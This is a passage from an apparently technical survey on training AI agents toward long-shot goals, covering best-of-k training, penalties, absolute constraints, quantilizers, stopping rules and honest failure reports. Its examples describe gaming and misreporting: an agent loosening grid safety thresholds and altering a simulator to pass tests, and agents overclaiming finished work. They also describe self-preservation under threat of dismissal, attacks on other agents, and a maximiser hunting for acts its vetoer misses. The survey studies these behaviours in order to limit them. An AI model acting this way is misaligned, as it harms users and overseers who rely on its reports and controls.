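The theorem is valid for this model of training, but Liu's summary that reinforcement "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" is broader than the theorem supports. As Liu also shows, the loss disappears if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, and it can disappear if a fairly general strategy replaces specialised ones. The model also leaves out the possibility that training creates new strategies.

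Some newer experiments found no narrowing. *AuXSpec* (2026) trained a model to write formal specifications of what programs should do. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 96.3% of the test problems and its starting model solved 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and missed one that the starting model solved. It also solved more problems with eight attempts than the starting model did with 256. The gap shrank as the number of attempts grew, but the trained model had little room left to improve.

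Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in agents that work in many steps. On four benchmarks, the trained agents stayed ahead of the original models as the number of attempts increased, even though their individual actions were no better on average. When both versions of Qwen3-4B faced the same situation in a programming task, the trained one chose the better action 46.8% of the time. Just after a mistake, it did so 67.3% of the time, so its main advantage was in recovering from errors.

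Task length may explain much of the disagreement. An agent that handles each of 20 steps correctly with probability 80% completes all of them 1.2% of the time. At 90% per step, it succeeds 12% of the time. Training can therefore make a long solution far more likely even if the original model could already perform every step. Zhu and colleagues found evidence for this. The trained agent's individual actions were fairly ordinary by the original model's probabilities, but the trained agent was far more likely to produce the whole successful sequence.

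The advantage depended on having enough steps. With a quarter of the full step limit, the trained Qwen3-4B solved 29.2% of the programming tasks within eight attempts, compared with 34.0% for the original. With the full limit, it solved 59.0%, compared with 48.3%. Varying the limit during training raised the trained model's score to 38.1% under the reduced limit and 61.2% under the full one. A developer who doesn't know how many steps an agent will have should probably vary the limit during training too.

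Where narrowing does occur, best-of-k training also seems to reduce it. Matrenok and colleagues trained two models, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, on older mathematics problems and tested them on the 2026 AIME. Models trained on average reward usually gained the most on a single attempt, but models trained with k above 1 did better when given many attempts.

Narrowing is a real risk on short problems that the original model can sometimes solve by itself, but it is much less certain on long tasks. None of these experiments involved open research problems. A developer who plans to make hundreds of attempts should compare the trained model with the original at that number of attempts, because the model with the higher success rate on a single attempt can do worse over hundreds.

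### Harm from attempts that fail

A best-of-k objective, like any objective that counts only success, does not penalize the harm that failed attempts do. Suppose a careful agent has a 1% chance of success per attempt and does no harm, while a reckless one has a 1.1% chance of success and a 5% chance of damaging a shared machine. Over 64 attempts, the careful agent has a 47% chance of succeeding at least once, and the reckless one has a 51% chance. Best-of-64 training therefore favours the reckless agent, although it causes an average of 3.2 damaging incidents over those attempts.

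If the objective includes the costs, the result changes and the careful agent does better. With the running example's prize and cost, and a further cost of $20,000 per incident, 64 attempts have an expected value of about $218,000 for the careful agent and about $170,000 for the reckless one. Average reward also ignores the damage unless the designer subtracts it, but it gives the agent less reason to take risks for a slightly better maximum.

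A toy example by Walder and Karkhanis shows how the incentive grows with k. The agent aims at a point on a line, with some random error. The reward rises as the attempt lands closer to 1 but drops to zero beyond that. As k increases, the best place to aim moves closer to 1, and more attempts overshoot. Overshooting is harmless on a computer, but this would be a bad way to train an agent to choose drug doses, where an overshoot could harm a patient.

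The objective also assumes that someone can identify the successful attempt without expense or risk. It counts one correct proof among 64 as a complete success, which is reasonable if a proof checker can find the correct one. If human experts have to read all 64, checking the proofs may be more expensive than generating them. In drug research, testing a candidate that fails can take years and injure patients, so the designer should penalize the agent for every candidate it submits.

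## Limiting what the agent may do to succeed

Suppose breaking into another laboratory's computers would raise an agent's chance of reaching a goal by one percentage point. If the goal is worth $1 billion, the break-in is worth $10 million to an agent that maximises expected value, so a penalty of less than $10 million won't stop it.

A penalty deters the agent from a forbidden action only if the expected penalty exceeds the value of the goal multiplied by the increase in the chance of success. Suppose the goal is worth $1 billion and the action raises the chance of success by one percentage point. If the agent expects to escape detection nine times out of ten, the penalty has to be above $100 million. The designer also has to guess in advance how valuable the goal might become. If detection is certain, a $20 million penalty is enough for a $1 billion goal, but it fails if the agent later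 decides that the goal is worth $3 billion. An agent that maximises only the probability of the goal ignores fines of any size.

Penalties suit harms that have a price. If an agent might wear out a $20,000 machine, a penalty of $20,000 makes it weigh that cost against the benefit. For acts that the designer would not accept for any result, a constraint is more suitable because it removes them from the agent's options, however valuable the goal is.

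### Absolute constraints

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes training AI systems with constraints that hold no matter how much good breaking them would do. The idea comes from absolutist moral theories, according to which no number of cured headaches could justify killing someone.

His main argument is that an agent that wants to do something terrible is probably mistaken. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 in a billion chance that killing a million people would ever be right for an agent, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent's goals are bad enough to make it want to. If the agent then proposes the killing, the odds are about a million to one that its goals are bad. The argument is weaker for milder acts. An agent that wants to use a colleague's computer without asking might have a good reason fairly often, so an absolute ban would sometimes block useful work.

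Barrington also expects constraints to make agents easier to correct. An agent close to a billion-dollar solution has a strong reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. Earlier proposals relied on balancing the agent's incentives so that it would be indifferent to the off switch, but that balance is very hard to get right. With a constraint, the agent can prefer to keep running and still have a duty to leave the switch alone.

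A constraint rules out a shortcut even if the agent knows the shortcut would work. A designer might instead try to protect people by giving the agent a false belief, such as that the shortcut never works. Barrington warns that a capable agent may discover the truth or draw further false conclusions from the belief.

None of this helps if the designer states the constraint badly. Barrington's own example is a ban on killing that leads an agent to make people so miserable that they kill themselves.

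### How much risk of a breach to allow

Almost every act has some chance of breaching a constraint. A program might contain a bug that damages someone else's data, and a drug that passed every test might still kill a patient. A constraint that forbids any risk of harm would therefore stop the agent from doing almost anything, but one that forbids only acts that are certain to do harm would allow almost everything. An infinite penalty for harm is as restrictive as forbidding any risk, because even a minute chance of incurring it outweighs any finite prize.

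Barrington's solution scores each act on its expected value and on how seriously it is expected to violate the agent's duties. He rounds the duty score to the nearest multiple of some number n. The agent picks the act with the best rounded duty score and uses expected value to break ties.

For example, let one breach have a duty score of −1 and let n be 0.01. An act with a 0.4% chance of a breach has an expected score of −0.004, which rounds to zero, so the agent may take it if it is valuable enough. At 0.6%, the score rounds to −0.01, and the agent refuses the act if it has an alternative that scores zero. The limit is therefore 0.5%, and it drops to 0.0005% for a breach a thousand times as bad. Barrington rounds the expected score because a probability cut-off would set the same limit for both breaches.

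Under any such threshold, risk accumulates as the agent repeats its acts. If an agent performs a hundred independent acts, each with a 0.5% chance of a breach, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.995^100, or about 39%. An agent that checks each act separately can therefore stay within the limit every time and still be likely to do harm before long.

*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) raised this objection against absolutist theories in general. In its example, a skier is about to start an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot him. Shooting him is wrong if he is innocent, but nobody is sure whether he is acting deliberately. Suppose the rule permits the shot if the chance that he is innocent is below 5%, and there are two such skiers on different slopes, each with a 4% chance of being innocent. The rule permits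 each shot on its own but forbids the two together, because the chance of killing at least one innocent person is then 7.8%.

Barrington suggests making the rounding stricter as the agent takes more risks. A designer could allow a total risk of 0.5% for a project, which leaves about 0.005% for each of a hundred acts. This works only if the designer decides what counts as one project, because small allowances add up across many agents, and an agent that can start a copy of itself with a fresh allowance has no effective limit on its total risk.

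Long-shot goals make the problem worse because they usually take many attempts and a valuable goal gives the agent a reason to use the whole allowance. If an act has a 0.4% chance of a breach and raises the chance of achieving a $1 billion goal by 0.001 percentage points, its expected value is $10,000 before subtracting any expected harm. The agent will therefore take the act unless it values the harm of a breach at more than $2.5 million.

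### Consistency and training

An agent with constraints of this kind doesn't maximise expected value. Barrington illustrates this with Ronnie, who has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. Ronnie is pointing a revolver at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the gun would fire, many other people will die unless he pulls the trigger. If it wouldn't, pulling the trigger only frightens her. A 1% risk of killing is within his limit, so he pulls the trigger for the chance to save the others. Yet if he knew whether the gun would fire, he would refuse in either case, because pulling the trigger would either certainly kill Amber or frighten her for nothing.

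Ronnie's choices break a principle equivalent to the last of von Neumann and Morgenstern's assumptions. One might therefore worry that other people could exploit him, or that a capable agent would learn to drop its constraints. Barrington replies that exploitation only leads to less valuable outcomes, which an absolutist already accepts for the sake of duty. He adds that training need not push the agent to maximise value, because the designer can reward it for respecting its duties.

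A more practical consequence of the example is that an agent may do better by not finding out whether it is about to cause harm. Suppose running a program would add $10 million to the expected value of a project, with a 0.4% chance of damage that the agent counts as a $1 million loss. A free check would reveal whether the damage will occur. If it will, the constraint forbids the run, and the agent gives up a net gain of $9 million. The check therefore costs the agent an average of 0.4% × $9 million = $36,000, so the agent would skip it. A designer who allows some risk should also require the agent to make reasonable checks.

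Barrington describes two ways to train such an agent. One is to punish it for taking excessive risks even when they turn out well. An agent that prescribes a painkiller with a 50% chance of killing the patient is punished even if the patient recovers. The other uses two separate modules, a maximiser that proposes acts and a vetoer that blocks those with too much risk. Barrington expects the maximiser to learn that forbidden acts are worthless because the vetoer will block them. It may also learn which forbidden acts the vetoer misses. If the maximiser can generate 1,000 forbidden acts and the vetoer misses 1% of them, about ten will get through, and the maximiser has an incentive to find them.

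### Quantilizers

Constraints require the designer to list unacceptable acts. The quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), limits harms that nobody has listed. It starts from a trusted distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as how often a careful human researcher would take that action. It ranks the actions by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random in proportion to the trusted probabilities.

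If D(a) is the trusted probability of an action a, the quantilizer picks a with probability at most D(a)/q, since cutting the distribution down to a fraction q can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely. Averaging over all actions gives

expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution.

With q = 0.1, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution, and with q = 0.01 it is at most 100 times. The designer doesn't have to know what the harms are. For example, an agent designed to lower cancer rates is unlikely to do so by giving people another fatal disease, because a careful researcher would hardly ever do that. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), quantilizers are also the best strategies among those that limit harm in this way.

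MIRI notes that quantilization depends heavily on the trusted distribution and does badly in repeated games. If an agent quantilizes each of ten steps separately with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of steps can become 10 billion times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution, so the designer should apply q to whole plans.

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that the guarantee also depends on what the designer has left out of the utility function. If the designer may have left out harms, but only a limited amount of benefit, quantilizing gives the best guarantee. If the omitted harms and benefits could both be unlimited, copying the trusted behaviour is the only approach with any guarantee.

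Carey also tested quantilizers in three simple games with misleading rewards. In one, a simulated robot was rewarded for leaning forward, when the real aim was to hop as far as possible, and an agent that maximised the reward fell over. Quantilizers did better than maximisers in all three games, but they did clearly better than plain imitation of human play in only one, with q = 0.01, and somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

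### What a quantilizer costs on a long shot

Suppose the trusted behaviour reaches the goal once in a million attempts, and the quantilizer can identify the successful actions perfectly. Those actions make up the top millionth of the distribution. For a 50% chance of success, q has to be 2 in a million, so that half of the actions it samples from succeed. The bound on harm is then 1/q = 500,000 times the expected harm of the trusted behaviour.

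| Success rate of trusted behaviour | q for even odds of success | Bound on expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 25 times |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 500 times |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million | 500,000 times |

If one trusted attempt has a 1 in a billion chance of causing a disaster, the quantilizer's chance could be as high as 1 in 2,000. If the trusted attempt's chance is 1 in 100,000, the bound is above 1 and therefore useless.

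Harm need not increase that much, and it doesn't increase at all if harmful actions are no more common among the successes than elsewhere. Even the worst case is no worse than getting the same odds by repeating the trusted behaviour. A laboratory could get even odds by repeating it up to about 693,000 times and stopping at the first success. That takes 500,000 attempts on average, so it multiplies expected harm by the same 500,000. But the laboratory can notice small accidents and stop, whereas a quantilizer may cause the harm with its first action.

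We can also compare the harm with the value of success. If the goal is worth V, the trusted behaviour succeeds with probability p and its average harm is k, then as long as q is at least p, the quantilizer's guaranteed value is

(pV − k)/q.

The guarantee is positive whenever the trusted behaviour does more good than harm on average. For a goal worth $1 million and a success rate of 1 in a million, one trusted attempt brings in $1 on average. If it does 50 cents of harm on average, a quantilizer with a 50% chance of success is worth at least $250,000. If it does $2 of harm, the guarantee allows a loss of up to $500,000. Nobody can measure the average harm of careful research this precisely, because a 1 in a trillion chance of a trillion-dollar disaster adds $1 to it. Setting q below p is always a mistake here, because the chance of success is already 100% at q = p and lowering q further only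 raises the bound on harm.

Errors in the ranking matter more. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) groups quantilizers with "satisficers", which take the first action that is good enough. It explains that both rely on the intuition that an agent has to optimise harder to find a reward hack than to do the task. For a long-shot goal, the task is often harder to find than the hack, because false successes can easily outnumber real ones. A quantilizer that can't tell them apart will then usually pick a false one.

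*Embedded Agency* (2019) warns that as a designer keeps lowering q to make the agent succeed, performance can seem to improve while the risk increases, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. It adds that a quantilizer has no particular reason to make the agents it builds quantilizers too. Carey's games are little help in judging values of q as small as 2 in a million. The largest set of human play had 3,835 recordings, and that fraction of them is less than a hundredth of one recording.

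### Agents that aim at a set level

A satisficer has no upper limit on what it aims for, so it may still choose the most extreme plan available. The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and colleagues in the SatisfIA project are designing agents that instead aim for a set level, called an aspiration. In the simplest version, the agent must make the expected total of some quantity exactly equal to the aspiration.

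The agent first calculates the highest and lowest expected totals it could achieve from each state. If the aspiration lies between them, it picks one action that would fall short of it and another that would exceed it, and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the aspiration. It then sets a new aspiration for the next state and repeats the process. In the project's example, an agent that should bring home 2.5 apples on average can walk to the market and buy three with probability 5/6, and otherwise stay at home.

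An agent with an aspiration can usually choose among many plans that meet it, whereas very few plans achieve a maximum. Heitzig and colleagues want the agent to use this freedom to choose safe plans, such as those that change the world less. Without such a criterion, the freedom is dangerous. An agent asked to restore the Earth's average temperature could meet that target in expectation by tossing a coin between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect.

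The aspiration can also be a probability of reaching the goal. In the running example, suppose the best plan is B, with a 2.5% chance of success. The agent can't meet an aspiration of 50%, and an aspiration of 2.5% forces it to choose plan B, as a maximiser would. At 2%, it can use plan A every time, or use plan B 80% of the time and do nothing otherwise. For a long-shot goal, the aspiration must therefore be below the best achievable chance, which the designer often doesn't know. Setting the aspiration as a share of the agent's own estimate of that chance, such as 80%, avoids impossible targets.

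With that share fixed, the agent has to give up more as it makes progress. Suppose it finds a key lemma that raises the best achievable chance from 2.5% to 60%. The aspiration rises in proportion, from 2% to 48%, so the agent is now supposed to give up 12 percentage points, worth $60,000 at the usual prize, although the problem is nearly solved. A designer would probably want to raise the aspiration then, or apply the reduction only to plans with a risk of harm.

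An aspiration also doesn't rule out forbidden shortcuts. If an agent could break into the verifier and guarantee a pass, it could meet a 2% aspiration by doing so 2% of the time and otherwise doing nothing. Only the safety criterion would exclude that plan. A practical obstacle is that current agents based on a single large neural network aren't built the way Heitzig and colleagues assume, with a decision algorithm that engineers write by hand and keep separate from the agent's model of the world.

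### Misspecified objectives and capable agents

All these methods are meant to limit the damage when an agent's objective is slightly wrong. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how accurate an objective would have to be to make such limits unnecessary. They study consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes and ignore how the agent brought them about. Long-shot goals usually need such objectives, because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

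In one example, a coding agent manages software for an electricity grid. Its objective is to have few outages and pass simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer can forbid both tricks after seeing them, but there are too many others to list in advance.

The mathematical model makes several strong assumptions:

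- The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about its environment.
- The agent knows the environment perfectly and finds the best possible plan for its objective.
- The true values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other.
- Optimising an unrelated objective would give results much worse than acting at random, because a random agent isn't competent enough to do much damage.

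Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if its value is below a threshold v, which lies between the value of optimising an unrelated objective and the value of acting without any information. They prove that, to avoid catastrophe, the objective must contain at least

(1/a) × [v log₂(v/e) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − e))]

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here e is the average value of optimising an unrelated objective, plus half its standard deviation. The number a is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, for whichever outcome is easiest. If a is small, the designer has to describe many acceptable outcomes, because most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

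For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome could take terabytes and that the designer might need millions or billions of outcomes. The formula gives figures that large only if acceptable outcomes are almost inconceivably rare. With v = 0.5, e = 0.001 and a = 1 in a billion, it requires about 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes, which is a lot of instruction but easy to store. How worrying the theorem is depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

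The independence assumption is also unrealistic, because people can usually tell that two similar outcomes are about equally good. Marklund and colleagues extend the proof to groups of equally valuable outcomes, and argue that a would stay just as small if all the outcomes in a group are attainable or unattainable together. If they aren't, the requirement can drop sharply. For example, if a group has a million outcomes and each independently has a 1 in a million chance of being attainable, there is a 63% chance that at least one is.

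One of the paper's two recommendations is to limit the agent's capability, by keeping its behaviour close to a harmless starting point or by stopping its training early. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, some objective and some degree of optimisation give better results than acting without information, however little information the objective contains. The proof doesn't show how to find that objective and degree of optimisation, or how large the improvement is.

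The right degree of optimisation may be hard to find for low-probability goals. A common method maximises λ times the expected score, minus a measure of how far the behaviour has moved from its starting point. If success scores 1, failure scores 0 and the starting behaviour succeeds once in a million, the chance of success is 0.8% at λ = 9, 50% at λ = 13.8 and 98.5% at λ = 18. Raising λ also multiplies the odds of every reward hack that scores 1, so a setting high enough to allow success allows the hacks too.

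The other recommendation is to let the agent keep learning what people want, from feedback and by asking questions when it is unsure. The theorems don't cover agents that do this. They also don't directly cover models whose training has ended, since such a model may not be optimising any explicit objective. The paper's claim that its results apply to any objective from current industrial methods is therefore less alarming than it sounds.

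### Unprecedented acts

An agent can also hand control to someone else in unfamiliar situations. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1 but which believes that a large negative reward, −L, is possible. After long experience of normal rewards, it has little to gain from a novel scheme that might bring such a loss. When its expected reward drops to −1 or below, it lets a trusted mentor act instead.

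Suppose L is 999, a failed attempt gives a reward of 0 and a success gives 1. The agent will try a novel plan with a 2% chance of success only if it thinks the chance of the terrible reward is below about 1 in 50,000. For a plan with a 1 in a million chance of success, the limit is about 1 in a billion. The agent therefore becomes more cautious as the goal becomes less likely, unlike a quantilizer, which becomes less cautious.

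Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that if an event has a sufficiently simple description and has never happened before, a mentor will trigger it before the agent's own optimisation does. These results are for an idealised agent that no computer could run exactly, and they assume that the mentors are safe.

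The safety result would seriously handicap research. "The proof checker accepts a solution to this problem" is a simple description of something that has never happened. If the description is simple enough for the theorem to apply, the agent's own optimisation can't produce the first solution, so the agent has to wait for a mentor to find it.

A designer can reduce this conflict by limiting the agent's effects on the outside world while leaving its search for ideas much freer. An agent could produce an entirely new proof just by reading papers, writing text and running a proof checker on an isolated machine, all of which mathematicians do every day. A quantilizer could then use a trusted distribution of these ordinary operations without treating every unfamiliar proof as suspicious. This separation is less useful in medicine, where somebody eventually has to give the new drug to a patient.

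## Deciding when the agent should stop

An agent that maximises only the probability of its goal has no reason to stop before it succeeds, because every further attempt adds something to that probability and the agent gives no weight to anything else, including the resources it uses. It stops only when somebody takes away its money, time or access.

An agent that maximises expected value stops when the next attempt costs more than it is worth, but this may never happen. If the agent assigns every attempt a 2% chance of success, the hundredth attempt has the same expected value as the first, regardless of the money already spent. To stop, the agent has to lower its estimate after failures, which means allowing for the possibility that it can't solve the problem.

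### The stopping rule in the running example

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the agent can solve the open problem. If it can, each attempt independently has a 4% chance of success, and if it can't, every attempt fails. The first attempt then has the usual 2% chance of success.

A problem within reach produces n failures in a row with probability 0.96^n, while a problem out of reach always does. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the problem is within reach after n failures is therefore

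0.96^n / (0.96^n + 1),

and the next attempt succeeds with 4% of that probability.

| Failures so far | Chance that the problem is within reach | Chance that the next attempt succeeds | Expected value of the next attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2% | $9,700 |
| 25 | 26% | 1.06% | $5,000 |
| 50 | 11% | 0.46% | $2,000 |
| 75 | 4.5% | 0.18% | $590 |
| 102 | 1.53% | 0.061% | $6 |
| 103 | 1.47% | 0.059% | −$6 |

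The agent should stop after 103 failures, when it has spent $30,900. This plan has a 49.3% chance of solving the problem, and no plan could do better than 50%. Its expected profit is about $227,000. An agent whose only goal was to solve the problem would keep trying even after 1,000 failures, when the next attempt would have about a 1 in 13 quintillion chance of success.

If the solution is worth ten times as much, $5 million, the agent should stop after 160 failures. At $500 million, it should stop after 273. Each failure reduces the odds that the problem is within reach by 4%, so a tenfold increase in the prize justifies continuing through only about 56 more failures.

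Small errors in the stopping point have little effect on expected profit. With the $500,000 prize, stopping 57 attempts too late lowers it by about $5,000, while stopping 57 too early lowers it by about $25,000. A user who is unsure is therefore better off letting this agent run a little too long.

The calculation includes only the next attempt, which can be a mistake. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* proves that looking one step ahead is optimal in a problem with a fixed maximum number of steps if, once this rule favors stopping, it would continue to do so whatever happened next. Under some further conditions, this also holds without a maximum. The running example qualifies because each failure makes the next attempt less attractive.

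### What the stopping point depends on

The figure of 103 depends on how the agent arrives at its initial 2% estimate. The table compares three agents that start with it.

| What the agent believes | Failures before stopping, $500,000 prize | Failures before stopping, $5 million prize |
|---|---|---|
| 4% chance that the problem is within reach, 50% success per attempt if it is | 6 | 9 |
| 50% chance that it is within reach, 4% success per attempt if it is | 103 | 160 |
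| Unknown success rate, with a chance of 1/(50 + n) after n failures | 1,617 | 16,617 |

The last agent reasons as though it had already seen one success in 50 attempts. It never rules out a low but positive success rate, so its estimate of that rate falls slowly, and a prize ten times as large justifies about ten times as many attempts. Large stakes therefore justify little extra persistence only if the agent knows roughly how often it succeeds on problems it can solve.

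GPT-6 Astra's uneven record on the Erdős problems mostly resembles the first row, though about three attempts at each unsolved problem are too few to rule out a success rate of a few per cent. At the other extreme, an agent that knows a problem is within reach should keep trying, because its failures are not evidence that success is impossible.

The rule also changes if attempts build on one another. Suppose the next $300 attempt can't solve the problem but has a 1% chance of producing a lemma, after which another $300 attempt would have a 20% chance of success. An agent that looks one attempt ahead would stop, even though the two-step plan has an expected value of about $700. Even looking two steps ahead may not be enough. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives a statistical example where looking one or two observations ahead favours stopping, even though a plan that allows up to 41 observations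 favours starting. An agent whose work accumulates should therefore evaluate whole plans. It should also include the value of any results it can keep. *Bayesian Sequential Search with Censored Observations* (2026) derives the best stopping rule for a searcher that learns from each draw and can fall back on the best result so far.

Sometimes the agent should change its approach before it gives up. *A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* considers an object hidden in one of several boxes. If the reward is the same in every box, the searcher should either search the box with the highest chance of success per dollar or stop. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a proof lies along one approach, where each attempt would find it 4% of the time, and a 10% chance that it lies along another, where each attempt would find it 10% of the time. If every attempt costs the same, the agent should start with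 the first approach and switch after five failures. *Optimal Stopping in a Discrete Search Problem* adds a penalty for stopping with nothing and a place that nobody can search, which is like the possibility that the problem is out of reach. If the penalty meets a certain condition that doesn't depend on where the object is likely to be, the searcher can find the best stopping point by looking as many steps ahead as there are places to search.

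### Behaviour near a budget limit or deadline

A hard limit changes which actions are worth taking as it approaches. In the lemma example, the first $300 is well spent if the agent has $600 left, but wasted if it has only $300, because it would have no money left to use the lemma. An agent that can't keep unspent money may also turn to a desperate gamble, like the bold play of someone whose debt is due tonight.

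Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, point out that an agent with too few steps left for every required check must either fail the task or skip some checks. In a preliminary study, they lengthened travel-planning tasks from the usual 10–20 steps to more than 50, and separately made the tools unreliable. Both changes led agents to break more of the rules for their plans, especially explicit requirements such as the budget. Jiang and Tang attribute this to pressure, but both changes also make the tasks harder, so some of the violations may be ordinary mistakes.

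*BazaarBench* (2026) gives more direct evidence from simulated marketplaces where AI agents trade for consumers. The agents agreed to 1,921 deals under deadline pressure and 1,457 without it, but the share of completed deals linked to a seller's failure rose from 14% to 19%. In nearly all of these cases under pressure, the seller had promised the item to someone else. The increase didn't appear in the market built around GPT-5.5, so deadlines don't affect all models equally.

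Agents can also ignore a deadline. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) found that agents in negotiations adapted poorly to a time limit stated once at the start. Reminding them every turn to act with urgency worked better than giving them a countdown in seconds. However, telling an agent to hurry could encourage the kind of carelessness that *BazaarBench* found. It is safer to have software enforce the limit and to reserve part of the budget for checking and writing up a result.

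### Survival pressure

An agent may behave differently again if a loss can end its work. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies this with a "survival bandit". In each round, the agent chooses an action and adds the resulting gain or loss to its budget. If the budget reaches zero, the agent has to stop, but it never owes more than it had. It tries to maximise its total gain over a fixed number of rounds.

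Suppose an agent has $1 and chooses between two coins in each round. The silver coin always pays $1. The gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. Silver has the higher expected value, but an agent with $1 can lose only $1 on gold. With three rounds, starting with gold leaves the agent with $6.88 on average, compared with $6.50 if it starts with silver. With ten rounds, silver is better, because playing it every time guarantees $11, while starting with gold leaves an average of $10.

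Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more generally that an agent with a large enough budget picks the action with the highest expected value. When its budget is small, it tends to be cautious if many rounds remain, because bankruptcy would forfeit all later gains, and reckless if few remain. The agent can behave this way without a built-in preference about risk.

The recklessness harms a user who has to pay for damage the agent can't cover. If an agent with $300 left damages a $20,000 machine, it loses only the $300. The caution can also keep the agent from pursuing a long-shot goal. An agent that must keep producing results to stay in operation has a reason to prefer plan C, the special case it solves 90% of the time.

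The paper analyses two remedies with mathematics and small numerical examples:

- **Changing the rewards.** A larger penalty for the disaster has no effect, because the agent already expects to lose everything it has in that case. Rewarding a safe alternative works if the alternative can't lead to the same disaster.
- **Lengthening the horizon.** An agent that plans for more rounds has more to lose from bankruptcy. The smaller the safe action's advantage in survival, the more rounds this takes.

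A longer horizon could easily make a research agent too cautious. A simpler approach is to give each project a budget and end the project when the budget runs out, with no other consequences for the agent.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also gave the coin game to five language models from 2024 and 2025. In the three-round game, the three reasoning models chose gold when they had time to think and silver when told to answer quickly. The other two models, which lacked extended reasoning, chose silver. All five chose silver in the ten-round game. The researchers present this as an illustration. Since gold was the correct answer to the question they asked, the result is better evidence of how the models calculate than of a desire to survive.

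Other experiments on survival pressure have had mixed results. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) describes an agent that manages a company's financial data and faces dismissal if the company keeps losing money. Most of the models tested considered risky ways to preserve themselves. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), by contrast, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always kept to their task of fetching treasure despite a risk of dying in the simulation. Wording also mattered. GPT-4o attacked other agents 83% of the time in a survival scenario but 17% of the time when the researchers called it a game. A designer can avoid this uncertainty by leaving threats of dismissal out of the instructions.

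### Agents that stop too late or too early

Current agents are poor at recognising when they are about to fail. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded five models on puzzles, information searches, software repairs and warehouse management. They then replayed each run to the same model one turn at a time, asking it either to estimate the remaining cost or to declare the task impossible. On failed runs, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

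Stopping a run as soon as the model declared the task impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens (the units of text that models process) used on failed runs, but it would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When success is unlikely but valuable, whether to accept that loss depends on whether the budget covers every worthwhile attempt. Suppose that, in the running example, stopping on such a signal saves 64% of the cost of failed attempts but ends 7% of the attempts that would have succeeded. This saves about $190 per attempt and loses $700 in expected value, so a laboratory with enough money for every worthwhile attempt should ignore the signal. If money is limited and there are many similar problems, the savings pay for more attempts, and the same budget produces about 2.5 times as many solutions.

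Agents also continue when they lack something essential. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, took tasks that several models had solved and removed the tools that every successful run had used. The nine models tested could answer STOP, but they wrongly continued on 23.5% (GPT-5.5) to 73.9% (Qwen3.5-9B) of the tasks. Cheng and colleagues report that splitting the work between a planner and an executor greatly reduced the average rate. It is much easier to notice that a tool is missing than that an open problem is out of reach, so these rates may understate how often agents would wrongly continue on long-shot goals.

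Agents also stop too early often enough to matter. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites studies in which training on short tasks led agents to stop with some of their allowed tool calls unused. An instruction to be persistent may therefore help one model and make another waste money.

### Rewards for admitting failure

An agent that stops without a solution still has to report honestly that it didn't find one. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity* suggests that training may discourage such reports, because a judge can rate an agent that admits its work is partial below one that claims to have finished.

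More capable agents don't necessarily admit failure more often. *CURA* (2026) compares two computer-using agents on the same 361 tasks. The weaker one solved 113 and declared failure 142 times. The stronger one solved 290 and never declared failure, although it failed 71 tasks. The two models were trained differently, so capability may not be the cause. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) found that how often a model discloses its failures can also vary between repeated training runs when the training doesn't reward disclosure.

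*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) recommends scoring an agent's report separately from its work. Two reports on the same work, one accurate and one exaggerated, should earn the same credit for the task but different scores for honesty. The paper warns that agents may learn to evade an imperfect detector of false claims. It also notes that nobody has yet tested whether giving agents this feedback makes their reports more honest without reducing progress.

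Suppose that, for a long-shot goal, a confirmed solution scores 1, an honest report of failure scores 0 and a false claim scores −9. The agent then gains by claiming a solution only if it is more than 90% sure of it. It still has a reason to make an attempt with a 2% chance of success, because it loses no points for reporting failure honestly. But if nine in ten false claims are mistakenly confirmed, their average score is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so lying scores as well on average as admitting failure.

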